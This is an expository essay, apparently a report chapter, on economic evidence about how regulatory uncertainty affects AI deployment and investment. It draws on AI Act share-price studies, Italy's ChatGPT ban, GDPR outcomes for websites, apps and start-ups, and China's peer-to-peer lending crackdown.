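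Next, the company would explain in its own words why any date had changed. Researchers would sort the reasons into strict rules, unclear rules, doubt about dates, doubt about enforcement and causes unrelated to the law. They would also ask how many weeks of testing the company had planned and how many it had done, since many companies could supply those numbers from a project schedule but few would admit to skimping on safety.

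An experiment like that of Lee and colleagues could isolate the effect of ambiguity. One group of managers would read that a new rule will certainly add €400,000 to the cost of a hiring tool. Another would read that the rule is equally likely to add nothing or €800,000, and that they will learn which in a year. The average cost is the same, so any difference in their launch dates or planned testing would come from the uncertainty. Two more groups would read the same texts with a promise to exempt tools already on the market. If the exemption brought launches forward more when the cost was uncertain, ambiguity would add to the rush to launch.

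The managers would still only be stating their intentions. Researchers could return a year later and compare the answers with what each company had launched and when.

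## What share prices and start-up investment show

Share prices reflect what investors did with their own money, so they don't share a weakness of surveys, where managers describe plans they may never carry out. Economists use two methods to look for a law's effect in such data.

An event study measures how much a share's price moved around an announcement, beyond the move expected from the change in the market. This difference is called the abnormal return. Suppose a software company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day a government proposes an AI law, and the company's shares rise only 0.2%, the abnormal return is −1%.

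A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar, unaffected group. If the number of new AI start-ups rose 10% in the EU after a proposal and 30% in the United States, the estimated effect would be −20 percentage points, even though the number in the EU had risen. The estimate is right only if the number would have grown at the same rate in both places without the proposal.

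Neither method on its own isolates the effect of ambiguity. While the rule for the hiring tool is unsettled, the developer waits, and the project is worth €2.73 million to it. If legislators announced a strict rule, the project would be worth nothing. If they announced a lenient one, the developer would launch at once and the project would be worth €5.55 million. Both announcements would remove the doubt, but the first would lower the developer's share price and the second would raise it. The price reaction therefore shows whether the news was good or bad for the company, but doesn't measure how much the doubt had been costing it.

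### Share prices and the AI Act

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper from August 2026, examines how share prices responded when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast hiring of AI staff earned higher returns around the announcement than other companies. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, and for companies with a stable EU presence or earlier experience of compliance. Size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the effect.

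The paper's explanation is that experience of working under EU regulation is an asset, which it calls "jurisdictional capital". A maker of hiring software that already has European lawyers and auditors can adapt to a new law more cheaply than a rival without them. This supports the view that legal change alters which firms deploy. Sales data provide some further evidence. Companies with strong EU roots and growing AI staff later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their peers had weaker roots there.

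The result is a difference in returns between companies, so it doesn't show whether the proposal made AI companies as a group more or less valuable. An established company can gain simply because investors expect its rivals to leave the market. The proposal also made a law more likely while giving investors a rough idea of what it would contain. Investors had expected something of the kind since the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, so the higher returns could mean that the draft was milder than they had feared.

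Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 announcements about AI by large listed European companies between 2015 and 2024. Share prices fell over three days by an average of 0.176% relative to the return predicted from the market. They did no better or worse when the announcement mentioned EU rules such as the AI Act. Investors may not have cared about the Act, or they may already have known which companies it would affect. Companies also choose whether to mention a law, and a company that expects trouble from it has a reason not to.

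### Do investors charge extra for regulatory doubt?

Vinals Musquera and Brennen argued that unpredictable rules raise the cost of financing AI projects. This is plausible because investors pay less for shares that expose them to a risk they can't spread across other investments, and so earn more on average. A company that sells shares at the lower price needs projects with higher returns to satisfy them.

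In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) looked for such a premium among American companies. Shen measured the proportion of AI terms in each company's earnings calls with analysts, then compared share returns from July 2009 to June 2023. When companies were weighted by size, the tenth that talked most about AI returned 0.96 percentage points a month more than the tenth that talked least. When all companies were weighted equally, the tenth that talked most returned 0.32 points a month less, a gap that could be due to chance.

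Shen attributes the gap to regulators targeting big, established AI companies, which leads investors to demand higher returns for holding them, while small companies mainly offer exposure to new opportunities. If the whole monthly gap were compensation for regulatory risk, it would add about 11.5 percentage points to the annual discount rate. For the hiring tool, that would cut the value of launching now from 1 to 0.05 and the value of waiting from 2.73 to 2.47. Many projects slightly less profitable than this one would no longer be worth launching immediately.

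But Shen infers the role of regulation mostly from company size. Too few companies discussed AI and regulation together for Shen to rank them by that measure. In a regression that gave each company equal weight, companies that more often discussed the two together earned *lower* returns. Small companies dominate that regression, so it neither supports nor rules out a premium among large ones. Another test, designed to allow for risks Shen had not measured, found mostly insignificant premiums. Shen acknowledges that this contradicts the hypothesis but notes that 168 months is a short sample for the method.

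High returns may also simply reflect AI improving faster than investors expected, in which case AI companies would have done well whatever happened to regulation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that companies whose shares move with AI news earned higher returns, and that the gap was wider around major model releases. But an important part of the gap built up on other days, so surprise releases don't fully explain it.

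Shen's event study is more direct. In the ten trading days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, shares in the 20% of companies most exposed to AI trailed those in the least exposed 20% by 1.84%. The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest companies. After the launch of ChatGPT, the most exposed companies had gained 1.49% more than the least exposed. The elections of Trump in 2016 and Biden in 2020 produced no clear difference. The fall after the executive order suggests that investors disliked it, although other news during those ten days may have affected prices. They were also responding to a new policy, and might have disliked a perfectly clear one just as much.

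### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT, with almost no warning, from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 from the rest of the EU and the UK, by industry, size and profitability. They treated information and professional services as the industries most exposed to ChatGPT. During the ban, shares in exposed Italian companies did 8.7% worse than the comparison predicted. The ban hit small and young companies harder than large and old ones, but Italian shares as a whole did not react significantly.

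A month without a chatbot can't explain a loss this large. A company valued at 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have feared longer restrictions, or something else must have moved these shares.

There are signs of both. Prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that doubt about future privacy rules may have kept investors away. If so, ambiguity caused part of the loss, but they did not test this explanation against others. More than half of the 8.7% comes from exposed companies elsewhere in Europe, which outperformed other European companies by 4.7% that month. When Bertomeu and colleagues compared exposed Italian industries only with other Italian ones, the gap was 1.5% after three days and 5.48% by the end of the ban. Most of it therefore appeared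 after the first three days, when unrelated news had more time to affect prices.

The fall in share prices is weak evidence of how much people cut their use of AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italians' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. As Bertomeu and colleagues note, searches for tools that disguise a user's location also rose, and a freelance programmer can install one more easily than an employee of a listed company can. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir, 2024) has replaced the 2023 paper, so the 50% figure is best treated as provisional.

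The share-price research led to a peer-reviewed article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which covers financial analysts instead of company values. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies.

### Start-ups and medical devices after April 2021

Listed companies are mostly large and established, so their share prices are weak evidence about businesses that were never founded. Crunchbase, a commercial database, has records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. A difference-in-differences comparison of these records shows a significant fall in new AI start-ups in the EU, relative to the United States, after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The fall also appears when the comparison includes the rest of the world.

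Founders may have been put off by doubt about the final text, or by the costs they expected even from a clear one. Several other changes also hit the two economies differently:

- The pandemic was still disrupting business in April 2021, and governments differed in how long they closed workplaces and how they supported companies.
- Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. This could have hurt American start-ups more, since they depend more on venture capital. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a summary of research on investment after the GDPR, such funding has averaged 0.7% of GDP in the United States and 0.2% in the EU.
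- After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, founders near OpenAI's American engineers and investors may have been quicker to build on it.

A fall that was already visible before ChatGPT's release would be better evidence against the AI Act than one that appeared in 2023. Even then, the result would be less precise than a database of 55,000 companies suggests, because the law varies between jurisdictions, not between start-ups, which leaves only a few independent comparisons. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in data on AI hiring and employment, where 24 European countries provided about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. An effect would have had to be roughly 4.5 times the size of the paper's estimate to be reliably detectable in that data.

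*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis, has the same problem in an extreme form because it compares only two countries, France and the UK. It finds that business adoption of AI was 35 percentage points lower where an AI law existed, but anything else that changed in one country and not the other could account for the gap. French employers had no new duties for about half a year after the AI Act entered into force, and Ion cautions that one year is too short to judge.

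Medical device approvals are a measure much closer to deployment, because most devices need approval before sale. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined approvals, patent filings and venture funding for health AI over six years. They found no sustained, significant change in approvals or patent filings after the Act was proposed. The funding results were mixed. Average funding differed between EU and non-EU countries in data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but this was a simple comparison of averages.

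The EU's Medical Device Regulation took full effect in May 2021, a month after the AI Act was proposed, and moved most AI medical software into higher-risk classes, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. That should have reduced approvals, while better technology should have increased them, so a flat total could hide both effects, along with a modest effect of the AI Act. Still, if doubt about the Act had led companies to hold back medical AI on a large scale, the approvals should show some sign of it.

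### A new rule, a ban or continuing doubt

These studies measure different things, and only some of them come near ambiguity.

| Evidence | What changed | Does it measure doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* | The EU proposed a new law | Mixed with news about what the law would say |
| Shen, executive order | The US adopted a new policy | Hardly |
| Shen, monthly returns | Nothing in particular; exposure to AI differed between companies | In principle, but AI's progress also affects returns |
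| Bertomeu and colleagues | Italy imposed a ban, then OpenAI restored the service | Only in the failure of prices to recover |
| Crunchbase start-ups | The EU proposed a law and then negotiated it | Mixed with expected compliance costs |
| Graham and Nur Akcan | The same | The same |
| Ion | The AI Act entered into force | Mixed with the law's expected costs |

Share options could help separate doubt from bad news. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and it costs more when investors expect the share price to swing widely in either direction. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* studied American companies exposed to an EU law on sustainability reporting. Their shares fell as the law advanced. The paper attributes the fall to investors demanding higher returns, partly because the shares became more volatile and option prices shifted.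 Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI companies while Congress debates its draft law. If doubt about the vote matters, options that expire after it should cost more than usual compared with options that expire before it.

### Record investment under unsettled rules

AI investment has boomed while the rules remained in doubt. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) put AI's share of global venture capital at nearly half. Investors put $189 billion into start-ups worldwide in February 2026, a monthly record, according to Crunchbase figures in the newsletter HumanXAI (2026). European start-ups raised $17.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 30% more than a year earlier, and 52% of it went to AI, according to HumanXAI's *Europe's $17.6B quarter reveals a continent betting on physical AI* (2026).

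The effect of ambiguity on investment is the difference between what investors spent and what they would have spent under clear rules. If AI funding doubled from 100 to 200 but would have reached 230 under clear rules, ambiguity reduced it by 30, even during a boom. Ambiguity may also have attracted some of the money, as investors backed companies that hoped to become too popular to ban before the rules were settled.

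The totals also mostly reflect a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo received 83% of February's money, and all other companies received about $33 billion. Bertamini and colleagues estimate that the largest deals make up about 73% of global AI investment by value. In Europe, the number of deals fell by 40% while the total grew, so the average deal more than doubled in size. These figures would not visibly change if a small maker of hiring software failed to raise €2 million because its investors did not understand the AI Act.

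Many indices of AI activity can also mislead because they are ratios. The OECD's AI hiring index compares the growth of AI hiring with the growth of all hiring, so it can rise because companies hired more AI staff or because they hired fewer of everyone else. The underlying counts are not public. Bertamini and colleagues found that the median European country's index rose from −4.32 in 2023 to 6.80 in 2024, partly a return to its level before 2021. Someone who saw only those two years might credit the AI Act, adopted in 2024, with a surge in AI hiring. AI's share of venture funding can mislead in the same way, since it rises when investors lose interest in other industries.

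### Investment and deployment can part company

Even a perfect measure of investment would not count deployments, because a profitable software company can add a CV-sorting tool to its payroll system without raising money. A start-up's location is also a poor guide to where it sells. The AI Act applies to systems on the EU market wherever the developer is based, so a founder who chooses Boston over Berlin must still comply to serve German employers.

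Less investment can also bring a launch forward. Suppose a start-up plans to test its hiring tool for a year and asks investors for enough money to operate for 18 months. If doubt about the law leads them to offer only enough for six, the start-up may launch after four months because it needs paying customers to survive. Job applicants would then face a less tested product.

None of these studies estimates how much harm the lost or added products would have done to outsiders. The Crunchbase comparison gives a start-up that makes spelling checkers the same weight as one that scores borrowers. The IMF paper comes closest, because the advantage of companies with deep EU roots was greater in high-risk AI. If those companies did better where mistakes hurt people most, the public may have benefited from their experience of compliance. But share prices don't show whether that experience means better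 testing or merely better paperwork.

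## What happened under Europe's data protection law

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it began to apply on 25 May 2018. Economists have since compared firms' behavior between those dates with their behavior afterward. There is no comparable evidence yet for the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Firms had two years to prepare for the GDPR but could not know exactly what it would require of them. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues note in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that the law requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to protect data without specifying them. Firms also needed a legal basis for using personal data, and many were unsure whether they had to ask for consent or could rely on a "legitimate interest". Small companies had limited scope to copy the large platforms in advance. Jia, Jin and colleagues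 report in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025) that many platforms announced their own approach only around the start date, and that some later revised it.

### Little change before the start date

If ambiguity makes firms wait, many should have held back between 2016 and 2018, when they had the law's text but no rulings on it. Most of the evidence shows little change in those two years. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, which compares investment in European start-ups with investment elsewhere, reports considerably smaller effects after the law was adopted than after it took effect. Demirer and colleagues found hardly any change in how much data firms stored during this period, and cite a survey in which only 10% of firms expected to comply before May 2018.

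In a 2019 draft, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that investors did react early when investing outside their preferred industries. They responded to the law's adoption much as others responded later, when it took effect. These investors probably found it hardest to judge how the law would affect a business, because they knew the industry less well.

Many other firms may not have been paying attention. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) shows that Google searches for the law rose only slightly after 2016, then jumped in the quarter it took effect. The theory of waiting assumes that managers know about the legal uncertainty and weigh it, but a restaurant owner with a mailing list may have done neither.

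App developers had more reason to look ahead, because an app launched in late 2017 would earn most of its money under the new law. The number of new apps in Google's and Apple's stores started to fall before the law applied in May 2018. But when Janßen and colleagues adjusted for apps they had discovered late, they found little change before that date.

Neither store had a rush of new apps before the deadline, unlike the truck market before its new emission standards. This fits the theory, since the GDPR applied to existing apps as well as new ones, so a developer who released an app early gained at most a few months without the new duties.

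### Websites cut tracking, then resumed it

Most commercial websites use outside companies to supply adverts, count visitors or add social media buttons, and these suppliers often collect data on the visitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and found that, for EU visitors, the use of such suppliers fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect.

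The working-paper version, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), reports that by the end of 2018 websites were using as many suppliers as before. Their use of advertising suppliers, which had initially fallen the most, by 24%, was still 6% below its old level. Regulators had criticised the industry but fined nobody in it. In December 2020 France issued the first fines on websites for breaking the GDPR's rules on cookies, the small files that identify a visitor's browser.

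The websites may have been cautious at first because they did not know how strictly regulators would act, and relaxed when nothing happened. Removing a supplier is easy to do and to reverse, but costly to keep up, since adverts sell for about half as much without cookies. On this reading, websites learned that enforcement was weak long before they learned what the law required, and this greater certainty about enforcement made them less careful.

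Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more suppliers than websites with a large share, which is another sign of caution. Fines depend on worldwide revenue, and the researchers conjecture that mainly American sites cut more because they risked large fines for the sake of a few European readers. That would fit the earlier prediction that firms with the most to lose respond most strongly to an unclear rule.

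The law may still have had a lasting effect even though tracking returned to its old level, because tracking was growing everywhere. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, compared 294 publishers, some subject to the law and others outside the EU, from May 2017 to December 2019. Both groups used more trackers over time, but those subject to the GDPR ended up with about four fewer each than they would otherwise have had, a reduction of 15%.

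Even that estimate may be too low. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that sites for audiences outside the EU also cut their links to suppliers. If the GDPR led the comparison group to reduce its tracking too, the gap between the groups understates the law's effect.

### Fewer deals, fewer apps and less stored data

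In their summary of two studies, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, report that EU technology start-ups completed 26% fewer investment deals a month after May 2018, relative to American ones. First funding rounds fell by 18%. The effects were largest in the first six months, though some lasted into 2019. The fall was steeper for investors from further away:

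| Home of the investor | Fall in number of deals | Fall in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22% | 42% |
| Another EU country | 16% | 36% |
| The start-up's own country | 12% | 28% |

The 2025 study by Jia and colleagues found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21%, and the amount invested by 13%, relative to deals in the United States. NBER estimates the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the pullback eased over time. The data end in 2019, so this partial recovery began before regulators had settled many of the law's open questions.

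Comparing Europe with the United States does not rule out other explanations, such as a general loss of confidence in European technology. In a later revision, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) therefore also compare industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not. A general loss of confidence should have reduced investment in both. Funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19% in the data-dependent industries relative to the others.

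The largest reported effect was on apps, and it is also the most disputed. Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but the number jumped to 600,000 around the date the law took effect. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by 47%.

A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes much of the loss to Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple, which had always removed old apps from its store, had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues' figures don't rule this explanation out, because apps from six countries outside the EU left at about the same rate as European ones. That could mean the GDPR's influence reached far beyond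 Europe, or that Google was removing apps everywhere.

By late 2018, the number of new apps had also fallen by about half in Apple's store, which makes the fall harder to attribute to Google. But there was no unaffected group of developers for comparison, so a crowded market could still have caused some of it.

EU firms cut back their use of data and, unlike the websites, did not then recover. Demirer and colleagues used the records of a large cloud-computing company to compare businesses that operated only in the EU with similar ones that operated only in the United States. In the first year, the EU firms stored 13% less data and used 8% less computing power than expected from the comparison. In the second year, the gaps were 26% and 15%. The gap in storage stopped widening only in late 2020.

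### The cost of complying and the cost of not knowing

Suppose an app earns €4,000 a year and complying with the law would cost its developer €3,000. If the law were clear, the app would stay on sale. Because the requirements are vague, the developer would also have to spend €2,000 on legal advice and on changes that turn out to be unnecessary, so the app is no longer worth keeping. Researchers can see that the app is gone, but they cannot tell from this that ambiguity made the difference.

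None of the studies separates the cost of working out what the law meant from its other costs. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. That figure covers everything that made data more expensive, including better security, record-keeping, legal interpretation and the risk of fines. Since data is a small part of most firms' spending, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

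The research on investors comes closest to separating doubt about the law from the cost of complying with it. American investors pulled back further than European ones, which a clear cost alone doesn't obviously explain, because a start-up's compliance bill doesn't depend on who funds it. The Americans may simply have had better opportunities at home. But Jia and colleagues also found that joint deals between American and European investors became about 37% more likely, mainly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. A European partner can help judge whether a start-up complies with the law but can't make compliance cheaper, which suggests that doubt was part of the problem.

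A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues gives a rougher indication. Asked what made compliance difficult, 85% named administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". Ambiguity therefore stopped some deployments, though probably fewer than ordinary compliance work did. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate both effects.

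Results for companies as a whole are even harder to interpret. Frey and Presidente studied companies in 61 countries and, according to Vinals Musquera and Brennen, found that profits fell by 8% on average and sales by 2% at those heavily exposed to EU markets. Small technology companies lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. A vague law could produce this pattern because large companies can spread their legal fees over more customers, but so could a clear law with high fixed costs.

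The same difficulty affects Blind and colleagues' finding that firms moved from radically new products to incremental improvements. Vinals Musquera and Brennen suggest that uncertainty about how to comply may explain part of this shift. Improving an existing product raises mostly familiar legal questions, whereas a new use of personal data may raise questions that no regulator has answered. But new products may also need more data, which would make them more expensive even under a clear law.

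The studies of websites, apps and start-ups all end in 2018 or 2019, before the main fines and rulings, so they mostly show how firms behaved while the law was vague, not after its meaning became clearer. A better test would copy Stern's work on medical devices. When a regulator publishes guidance that explains one requirement without changing the penalties, researchers could compare the firms it affects with similar firms whose duties remain unclear.

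### Were the lost products harmful?

Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were more likely to go. Within a quarter, 30% of them had left Google's store, compared with 16% of the rest. The apps that remained were somewhat less intrusive:

| Share of apps asking for sensitive information | Before the GDPR | After |
|---|---|---|
| New apps | 50% | 44% |
| New apps, weighted by use | 57% | 47% |
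| All apps, weighted by use | 75% | 71% |

Part of this decline continued an earlier trend. When Janßen and colleagues allowed for that trend, the drop for new apps shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3. The departing apps accounted for only about 3% of total use, so even if all of them had misused their data, they would have affected few people. The more popular apps, which could do more harm in total, mostly stayed.

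The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, because developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, but the estimate excludes any gain in privacy.

On websites, the cuts were better targeted. Miller and colleagues found the clearest reduction in trackers that collect and share personal data. Advertising trackers declined little, even though they are among the main reasons for privacy complaints. Websites were also more likely to keep the largest suppliers. A week after the start date, the supplier market was 17% more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook, although this effect had faded by the end of the year. Visitors gain privacy when fewer companies track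 them, but they gain less if the remaining companies can already track them almost everywhere.

Website visitors may not have noticed much difference. Hu and Sastry (2019), in *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR*, examined a year of browsing by 16 people in the UK and China and found no lasting reduction in cookies from outside companies. Accepting the default on a site that offered a choice usually stored more cookies than visiting a site that offered no choice. The sample is tiny, but other research cited by Johnson and colleagues found websites loading cookies before visitors had agreed to them. Many websites seem to have added consent notices instead of taking more care with visitors' data.

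Nobody knows whether the data firms stopped storing was sensitive, because the cloud company's records show only how much data firms kept. The drop in computing suggests that firms gave up some data they were using, along with any they had forgotten to delete. A hospital might have deleted old patient files that hackers could have stolen, or decided not to collect records that would have improved its treatments.

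The law also created demand for safer products. Investment in European start-ups fell overall, but *Academic report*, a news item from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says investment in start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50%.

### From data protection to AI

Like the GDPR, the AI Act combines broad duties with fines based on worldwide revenue and relies on national regulators with limited staff. In a 2020 survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 data protection authorities said they lacked the people, money or technology they needed. If businesses respond to the AI Act as websites did to the GDPR, some will switch off doubtful features around December 2027 and switch them back on if no fines follow. This is most likely with software such as CV sorters and least likely with systems that are hard to remove and reinstall, such as surgical robots.

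Firms' slow response to the GDPR before 2018 is a less reliable guide to how AI developers will respond to the AI Act. The GDPR applied to more than 20 million firms, most of which had little to do with technology and employed no lawyer to follow the law's progress. Developers of high-risk AI are fewer and probably better informed, but an employer that buys their products may still ignore the AI Act until shortly before its obligations take effect.

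Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, expects the AI Act to affect investment in the EU in the near term. Its briefing *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) cites the fall in American deals after the GDPR and the later recovery. But the GDPR affected almost every start-up with customer data, while the AI Act's strictest duties cover only certain uses. A comparable fall across all AI start-ups would be likely only if investors could not tell which companies those duties covered, and the studies of risk classification suggest that this is sometimes hard to tell.

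Even after years of experience with a broadly worded law, companies and regulators may not know how it applies to a new technology. In 2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, Meta and its regulators were still working out whether the company could train AI models on public posts. The AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate level of accuracy" could raise the same difficulty each time developers find a new use for AI.

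The biggest difference is that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, exempts many products already on the market. Developers of hiring tools may therefore hurry to release them before the Act applies, even though there was no rush before the GDPR.

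## What happened in financial technology

Three cases from financial technology cover different degrees of regulatory clarity. Chinese online lenders started out with almost no rules and, unlike firms preparing for the GDPR, did not know whether a law was coming or who would enforce it. The rules for crypto-assets were contested. In the UK's supervised trials of financial products, firms received individual guidance from a regulator.

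### Chinese lending platforms without a regulator

Peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms are websites that match people with money to lend with people or small businesses that want to borrow. China's first opened in 2007. The sector was completely unregulated until July 2015, according to *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Ding, Kavuri and Milne, 2020). The government took another year to decide which officials should supervise it.

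*Monitoring Fintech Firms* (Chen, Hu and Zhang, 2023) counts the platforms that opened and closed each year. It uses news reports to identify which closures involved fraud, so it probably misses some.

| Year | Opened | Closed | Closures linked to fraud | Operating at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 93 | 6 | 4 | 147 |
| 2013 | 551 | 78 | 6 | 620 |
| 2014 | 2,128 | 303 | 145 | 2,445 |
| 2015 | 2,652 | 1,299 | 585 | 3,798 |
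| 2016 | 904 | 1,717 | 401 | 2,985 |
| 2017 | 420 | 715 | 67 | 2,690 |
| 2018 | 69 | 1,017 | 304 | 1,742 |
| 2019 (to October) | 0 | 140 | 12 | 1,602 |

Other counts differ, partly because platforms did not have to register with anyone. China's banking regulator put the peak at about 5,000 platforms and said three were left in November 2020, according to Caixin's *China’s 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020). No platforms remained by the end of that month.

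A peer-to-peer platform that only matches lenders with borrowers loses nothing when a borrower defaults. But most Chinese platforms promised to repay lenders if borrowers didn't, which effectively made the platforms banks. Huang (2022) argues in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* that competition pushed platforms to make these promises, because inexperienced lenders believed them and chose the platforms that offered them.

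The platforms could not afford these guarantees. Ding and colleagues report that in mid-2014 the average platform had registered capital of RMB 23.7 million, or $3.8 million. If it had guaranteed RMB 500 million of loans, defaults of 5% would have cost it RMB 25 million, more than all of that capital. A platform that couldn't cover its losses could close, or it could use new lenders' money to repay earlier ones, which is a Ponzi scheme. Ezubao, the most notorious platform, attracted about 900,000 investors before it collapsed in December 2015. Investigators found that 95% of the projects it claimed to finance were fake.

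These founders behaved much like the start-ups in the earlier example of a vague standard, which took no care because they had little to lose. But much of what they did was plainly illegal, since fraud and taking deposits without a licence were already crimes. The main doubt was whether anyone would enforce the law against a business that called itself a technology company.

### What the platforms did as rules approached

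In August 2016 China's government banned peer-to-peer lending platforms from guaranteeing loans, limited how much each borrower could owe, and required platforms to keep lenders' money at a bank. Analysts expected the rules to hurt small platforms more than large ones, according to Gulf Times' *China's big P2P platforms shrug off crackdown*. But shares in Yirendai, a large platform listed in New York, fell 22% overnight.

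Platforms also had to register with local officials, which created new ambiguity. Chen, Deakin and colleagues interviewed executives, lawyers and officials in 2017 and 2018 for *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (2021). They found that the rules were so confusing and changed so often that platforms could not register in practice. In Shenzhen, a platform apparently needed approval from seven government departments. It also had to use a bank with a local subsidiary, which ruled out the small banks. The big banks had little interest in the work and charged RMB 1 million to 2 million a year, about ten times what small banks had charged.

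Officials also kept moving the compliance deadline. Caixin's *Noncompliant P2P Lenders to Be Out by Mid-2018* (2017) reported that platforms had until the end of June 2018 to comply. Officials then issued a 108-item checklist and a new deadline of December 2018. In April 2019, the press obtained a draft that would have required national platforms to hold RMB 500 million in capital.

Founders did not rush to open platforms before the rules took effect. The number of new platforms fell by two-thirds in 2016 and by more than half in 2017. Opening early offered little advantage, since existing platforms had to register too. A December 2017 notice did favour early entrants, because only older platforms could hope to register, according to *终极杀器*, a commentary by the law firm Han Kun. But the notice could not cause a rush, because any platform opened in response would be too new to qualify.

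The number of platforms is a misleading measure of the danger to lenders. It fell after 2015, but annual lending kept growing, from RMB 2,063 billion in 2016 to a peak of RMB 2,805 billion in 2017. According to Ding and colleagues, 4,129 platforms had failed or run into serious trouble by the end of 2017, with RMB 33 billion of loans outstanding. A year later the totals were 5,417 platforms and RMB 177 billion. The platforms that failed or ran into trouble in 2018 had an average of about RMB 111 million in outstanding loans, compared with RMB 8 million for the earlier ones.

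Tuandai, one of the largest failures, collapsed in March 2019 with more than 220,000 investors and RMB 14.5 billion in outstanding loans, according to TechNode's *P2P lending in crisis as regulatory bubble pops* (2019). In August 2020, the head of the banking regulator said lenders across the sector had still not recovered RMB 800 billion (about $115 billion).

It is hard to say how much of this money was lost because of the crackdown. A Ponzi scheme has usually lost its investors' money long before it closes, but they find out only when new money stops arriving. However, Chen, Deakin and colleagues suggest that doubt about the platforms' future may have encouraged borrowers to default, in the hope that a platform would close before it could sue them. Platforms that had lent honestly could have failed for that reason.

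The closures also hurt borrowers. *Consequences of China's 2018 Online Lending Regulation and the Promise of PolicyTech* used individuals' credit applications to study the crackdown and found that it held back borrowers' economic development, which suggests that some of the closed platforms were useful.

### Whether supervision made a difference

Chen, Hu and Zhang measured how far 5,984 platforms were from the local financial regulator's office. Platforms further away were more likely to close. Their closures were more likely to involve fraud and less likely to be orderly, with assets sold to repay lenders.

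Officials may have visited nearby platforms more often, or fraudsters may have chosen offices far from officials. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at platforms that were already operating when a subway station opened within a kilometre, which made them easier to inspect. These platforms became less likely to close than others. A new station can also bring customers and staff, but fraudsters are unlikely to have chosen their offices with future stations in mind.

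A second test is less convincing. Hangzhou's government moved its offices in October 2016, and platforms left further from the offices later closed more often than platforms in other cities. But the difference appeared only in 2018, when large platforms were failing across China, so anything else that hit Hangzhou particularly hard that year could explain it.

The August 2016 rules made local financial offices responsible for every platform in their area. Before then, officials had no clear duty to check distant platforms. Distance mattered less after the change, which suggests that officials started checking distant platforms once they knew it was their job. This is the closest the Chinese evidence comes to isolating the effect of ambiguity about who enforces the law. But the rules also banned guarantees and capped loans, and closures increased everywhere, so clearer responsibility may not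 fully explain the change.

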